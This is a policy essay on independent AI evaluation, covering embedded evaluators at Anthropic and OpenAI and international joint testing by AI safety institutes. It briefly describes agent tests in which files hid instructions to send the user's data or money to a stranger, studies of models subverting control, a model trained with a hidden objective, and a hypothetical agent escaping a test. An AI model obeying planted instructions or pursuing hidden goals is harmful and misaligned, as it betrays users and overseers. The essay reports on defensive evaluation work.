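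### Examiners inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just made a similar promise, citing as a precedent the government supervisors who work inside large banks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto what they publish, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports.

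OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project on whether models try to subvert the methods meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

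| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Examiners at a large bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks | Permanent |
| Scope | Employee-like access | Agreed access to training, testing and internal use | A few models, selected tests and records | Nearly everything the bank has |
| Publication | Yes, without a veto | Yes, including the limits on its work | Yes, but no results on internal-only models | Mostly secret |
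| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information | Does not arise |
| Power to order changes | None | None | None | Yes |

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't tell the public what it finds about any such model. Apollo Research expects some of the worst risks to come from internal use. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can reveal which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

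In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This requirement would discourage the sort of employee who might have warned the FAA about MCAS. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

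Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, but details of how a company trains a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of risk.

METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to NPR, a related METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's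 research led to calls for new regulation.

The comparison with bank examiners is still misleading, because METR can only investigate and report. Examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, according to Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert at the University of Wyoming. Hill thinks that if AI companies choose the evaluators, control what they see and can ignore the results, the arrangement looks a lot like an internal compliance department. Her comments appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC story.

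METR can publish its findings, which gives it one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings are confidential. Secrecy can make it easier for everyone to put off a difficult decision. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors that its depositors knew nothing about.

METR's independence also has limits. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that many would fail the independence rules for accountants. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for their links to effective altruism, a movement that took the dangers of AI seriously early on. Strict independence rules would leave very few qualified people to choose from at first, as with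 hiring at the government institutes. Financial conflicts are easier to address than social ties. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably ask it to leave, whereas a bank cannot turn away its examiners. Congress could change this by requiring the largest developers to admit evaluators whom someone else assigns and pays, and by letting only a public body approve redactions. This would not require giving evaluators any power over releases, but they would still need a regulator with the power to act on anything alarming they found.

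## Do the institutes' network and the new international bodies amount to an agency?

A law that required developers to let evaluators in would apply only in the country that passed it. Since 2024, governments have had a network of AI safety institutes for work across borders. In 2026, 29 countries agreed to set up an AI organisation in Shanghai, and the UN Secretary-General asked for a worldwide framework.

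### A network without a secretariat

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU said they would cooperate on the science of AI safety. Six months later, ten institutes and government offices launched the network in San Francisco. They came from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India aren't members, and neither are Germany and Italy, although those two had joined the Seoul agreement.

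The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) calls the network a forum. Its members "plan" to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries, but they qualified each plan with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement gives the network no secretariat, budget or binding rules. Each institute works within its own national mandate.

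In December 2025 the members of the institutes' network renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members dropped "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had from theirs. The coordinator helps shape the work but can't tell the other members what to do.

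The members differ in legal power as well as money. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024) noted that the EU's AI Office was the only member with regulatory powers. The Office can require information from developers, but that power doesn't automatically allow it to pass the information on. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI site, warns that test findings may be commercially sensitive or affect national security, and that differences between the members' mandates make sharing harder.

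### Three scores for one model

Just before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download. They wanted to compare their methods rather than learn about the model, so they used public tests that were already too easy for it. One, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. Another, SQuAD 2.0, consists of questions about a passage of text, including some that the passage doesn't answer, to check whether the model makes something up.

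| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results (% correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| GSM8K, after joint debugging (% correct) | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (score out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains both gaps. In the maths test, all three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. When they shared their code and logs, they found that their software differed in how it extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much text it let the model write. Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points without any change to the model.

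The scores in the reading test differed because the teams deliberately used different methods. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions. The American team had it reason before answering and spent extra time improving the instructions, and it got a score 9.4 points higher than the British team's. The British team measured roughly what the model does when someone asks it plainly, while the American team came closer to measuring what it can do. In a test of weapons knowledge, the same choice of method could determine whether a model crosses a danger threshold.

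The margins in the table are far too small to cover these differences. They presumably describe chance variation within one team's method, so a government that saw only "73.3 ± 0.4" would not have known that a competent team elsewhere could get 82.7.

### Languages and agents

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform. Kenya's institute assessed the answers in Kiswahili, where models sometimes attached a disclaimer and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

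In July 2025 every member except the United States took part in a third exercise, on AI agents. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of private information. Some tasks asked an agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data could move. People then judged whether the agent had behaved safely:

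pass rate = tasks that people judged safe ÷ all tasks

The agents passed only about 40 per cent of the tasks in English, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In the earlier test, where models only had to answer questions, some pass rates reached about 99 per cent. The models and topics were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model that refuses to describe a crime may still help to commit one. The institutes also asked two other models to judge the agents, and these disagreed with the human judges in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases. This disagreement is a problem for automated testing, especially since the automated judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, as Adan and colleagues point out.

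One result in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily people could misread a safety score. On tasks involving private information, one model passed 8 percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team looked at what the model had done and concluded that it was worse at using the tools in Farsi, so it often failed to carry out the harmful instruction, and that it wasn't being more careful. The team predicts that models will become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

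In the other half of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on 119 hacking challenges. They started from the same settings and changed one at a time. Most changes made little difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could produce solved almost no extra challenges. This suggests that institutes can get fairly stable results once they share a set-up. However, more randomness in the output made one model worse, but Seah and colleagues name one model in their statistical analysis and the other in their main findings. Faults in the test computers also affected 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed.

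These exercises show less than the first about whether institutes working separately would reach the same answer, because the members mostly divided up the work. The leading institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model in any exercise. Canada, a rich country, has no such record either, so a lack of money isn't the whole explanation. An institute that has never run a test is in a weak position to challenge another's result. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025.

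The network has since turned to writing guidance. In July 2026 it met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells evaluators to score every model's answers by the same rules, but lets them vary the instructions when measuring the most a model can do. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, test agents and safeguards, or measure uplift, which are the parts governments most need for judging danger. UK AISI promises more on agents in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

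### How measurement laboratories came to trust each other

National measurement institutes such as NIST once had the same problem. A factory that buys a precision part from abroad needs to know that a foreign kilogram or volt is the same as its own. In 1875 seventeen governments signed the Metre Convention and created the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris. For more than a century the kilogram was defined by a metal cylinder in the BIPM's vault, and countries sent their copies there for comparison.

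In 1999 the directors of the national institutes signed an arrangement to recognise each other's work. CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), which the committee that supervises the BIPM drew up, sets out how it works. Several institutes measure the same quantity, for example by passing a weight from one to the next. The organisers work out a reference value and publish how far each institute was from it, along with the uncertainty of that difference:

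difference = institute's result − reference value

Suppose the reference value for a weight is 15 micrograms above one kilogram, and an institute reports 30 micrograms above, claiming accuracy to within 5. Because its result is off by 15 micrograms, the institute has to find a mistake or admit to a larger uncertainty. Everyone can see the discrepancy in a public database.

To have its certificates accepted in other countries, an institute needs a quality system as well as a good result, and it must list the measurements it can make and how accurately it can make them. Institutes from other regions review the list before it goes into the database. A manufacturer in Brazil can then have an instrument checked there and show the certificate to a customer in Germany, where the national institute recognises it.

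The arrangement isn't a treaty and creates no legal obligations. It covers only the institutes, so a regulator in the same country can ignore it. It still grew from 38 countries and two international organisations to 258 institutes by January 2021, according to the BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021). Henson and Guliyeva's *Review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA* counts more than 1,700 comparisons and says the system supports about 70,000 calibration and testing laboratories. The American and Chinese institutes both take part.

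The AI network's lack of a permanent staff is a bigger weakness than its lack of binding rules, which isn't necessarily a weakness. A treaty organisation with its own laboratories supports the voluntary arrangement of 1999 by coordinating the comparisons and keeping the database. The AI institutes also have a voluntary arrangement, but no such organisation to make it work.

The 2024 pilot shows that AI testing is still far from the consistency expected of measurement institutes. If the average of the three reading scores (77.8) is used as a crude reference value, following those institutes' method, the British result is 4.5 points too low and the American result 4.9 points too high. Both differences are more than ten times the margin that the institute reported. Measurement institutes with results like these would have to explain them before anyone accepted their certificates.

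### What could play the part of the kilogram?

AI evaluations tend to produce results that can't be compared with one another, according to *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), so the network needs a fixed reference for comparing its members' measurements.

The obvious candidate is a downloadable model, as in the pilot. In one way this is better than a metal cylinder, because every institute can have an exact copy that never wears out. The institutes would still have to agree on how to run it, since the hardware and any compression of the model can change its answers. It would also go out of date. Checking whether an institute can detect a model's ability to help someone make a weapon would require a model that has that ability, and such a model shouldn't be shared among ten countries.

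Nobody knows the true score of such a model, but institutes can still compare their work with a shared value, even if it isn't exactly right. The kilogram is an example. In 2019 governments replaced the metal kilogram with a definition based on a constant of nature, but the best laboratories' results still didn't agree well enough, so for now everyone uses an agreed "consensus value".

Another option is to build a model with a known flaw and see which institutes find it. Researchers at Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of four teams found the objective, and the fourth could use the model but couldn't see its weights or training data. A network could run such tests blind every year. They would show which institutes are good at finding planted flaws, though natural ones may be harder to find.

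The institutes could also agree on a fixed test procedure without defining an underlying quantity for it to measure. Engineers measure the hardness of metal by pressing a diamond cone into it with a set force and recording how deep it goes. The number means little apart from that procedure, but laboratories get matching results because they use the same cone, force and timing. The institutes could standardize a hacking test in the same way. A fixed procedure would work less well for finding the most a model can do, because that requires testers to keep trying new methods, and a developer could train its model to do well on a procedure that never changed.

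Governments sometimes accept foreign results without any reference object. Since 2019 the EU and the United States have relied on each other's inspections of factories that make human medicines, after officials spent years checking how the other side's inspectors worked. AI institutes could do the same by letting each other's staff watch tests and read logs. That is probably the quickest route to mutual recognition, at least among allies. It would be harder with unreleased models, because the developer would also have to let foreign officials see the logs.

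Even then, countries would be accepting only a measurement. Britain could trust an American finding that a model completes 28 of 32 steps in a simulated attack but set its own limit below 20 steps.

### Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, none of which belongs to the institutes' network. The organisation will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai.

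The new body's stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, mentions no power to test models, audit governments or make binding rules. The body has a much stronger legal form than the network, but its known authority is not much greater. A treaty organisation can have a staff and a budget, and can outlast the governments that founded it. These would help it train officials and share technology, which is what many developing countries want most.

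Its independence is harder to judge before it has a record. Having its headquarters in Shanghai doesn't settle the question, just as being based in Washington doesn't settle it for the World Bank. A fairer test will be whether it ever publishes unwelcome findings about a Chinese model.

### Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, with more than 250 participants from governments, companies, safety institutes and universities. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to back it with "independent, credible oversight". Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk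 management framework within a year* (2026).

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, he asks for comparable evaluations and common terms, and says that no single model of managing AI risk suits every country. His approach seems closer to the measurement institutes' arrangement than to the IAEA.

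The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, calls for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips and an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. An institute with its own computing power can repeat a test without asking anyone, so chips would help with the problem that Adan and colleagues describe, but they wouldn't give the institute access to unreleased models.

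A year is very short compared with the time it took to set up the IAEA, which President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 and which began work in July 1957. Guterres also can't see the framework through, because he leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

### What Washington objects to

The United States is the largest obstacle to a framework with real oversight. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. A few months later it voted against the UN scientific panel's members.

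But the United States hasn't left the institutes' network. It missed the third exercise, but the other members used hacking tests that the American centre had adapted, and the network's 2026 guidance builds on a NIST document. Washington seems willing to cooperate on measurement as long as nobody can turn the results into orders. A new body would therefore have a better chance of American support if it stayed near the bottom of the scale of authority, where all the present ones are:

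| Body or proposal | Power so far | What would move it up the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Institutes' network | Measuring, and advising on methods | Members agree to accept each other's results, and regulators use them |
| UN scientific panel | Advising | Governments use its findings in laws or negotiations |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | None known beyond promoting cooperation | Members give it standards to set or audits to carry out |
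| Guterres's framework | None yet | Governments agree on a testing regime and someone to oversee it |

Neither the institutes' network nor the new international bodies can make a company hand over a model or a government enforce a rule, so together they don't amount to an agency.

### Many bodies or one?

The best argument for several bodies instead of one agency is that different jobs need different members, as in standards writing. A few allies can share secret test results they would not show to 190 governments, while help with chips and training should be open to everyone. Several small bodies can also start sooner, and one can continue when another stalls. The network's third exercise went ahead without the Americans, and UK AISI kept testing and publishing while officials restricted what its American counterpart could release. If a single agency had done all this work, pressure from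 one powerful member might have stopped it everywhere.

The patchwork still leaves serious gaps. The institutes' network has no Chinese member, although China makes some of the most capable downloadable models. Nobody has a duty to tell other countries about an accident. Governments can join the body that asks the least of them and cite their membership as evidence that they are acting responsibly. Small countries suffer most from the duplication, because a ministry with three people who understand AI can't send them to Geneva, New York, Shanghai and every meeting of the institutes.

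A single agency would give such a country one place to go. It could have permanent staff, keep one database of tests and incidents, and use the same methods for American and Chinese models. It would also be harder for a government to ignore than a blog post from ten institutes. But the United States and China would have to agree on its powers, and they would probably agree only to weak ones. An agency without access to models could be worse than none, because governments might stop looking for anything better.

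For now, a patchwork of separate bodies is a better choice than a single agency, mainly because parts of it already exist. The most useful addition would be a small permanent office for the institutes' network, funded by members on a fixed scale. It could run blind comparisons, publish how much each institute's results differed from the others', and lend computing power to members that have none. It could also invite Chinese testers to join comparisons of downloadable models, which would not require any company's consent or the exchange of secrets.

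The need to report accidents is the strongest reason to bring membership closer to worldwide. An AI agent that escapes from a test in one country can attack computers in any other, and the victims may not know where it came from. Governments could agree to warn each other without giving anyone the right to inspect a laboratory. They did this for nuclear accidents in 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, which the Soviet Union took two days to disclose to the world.
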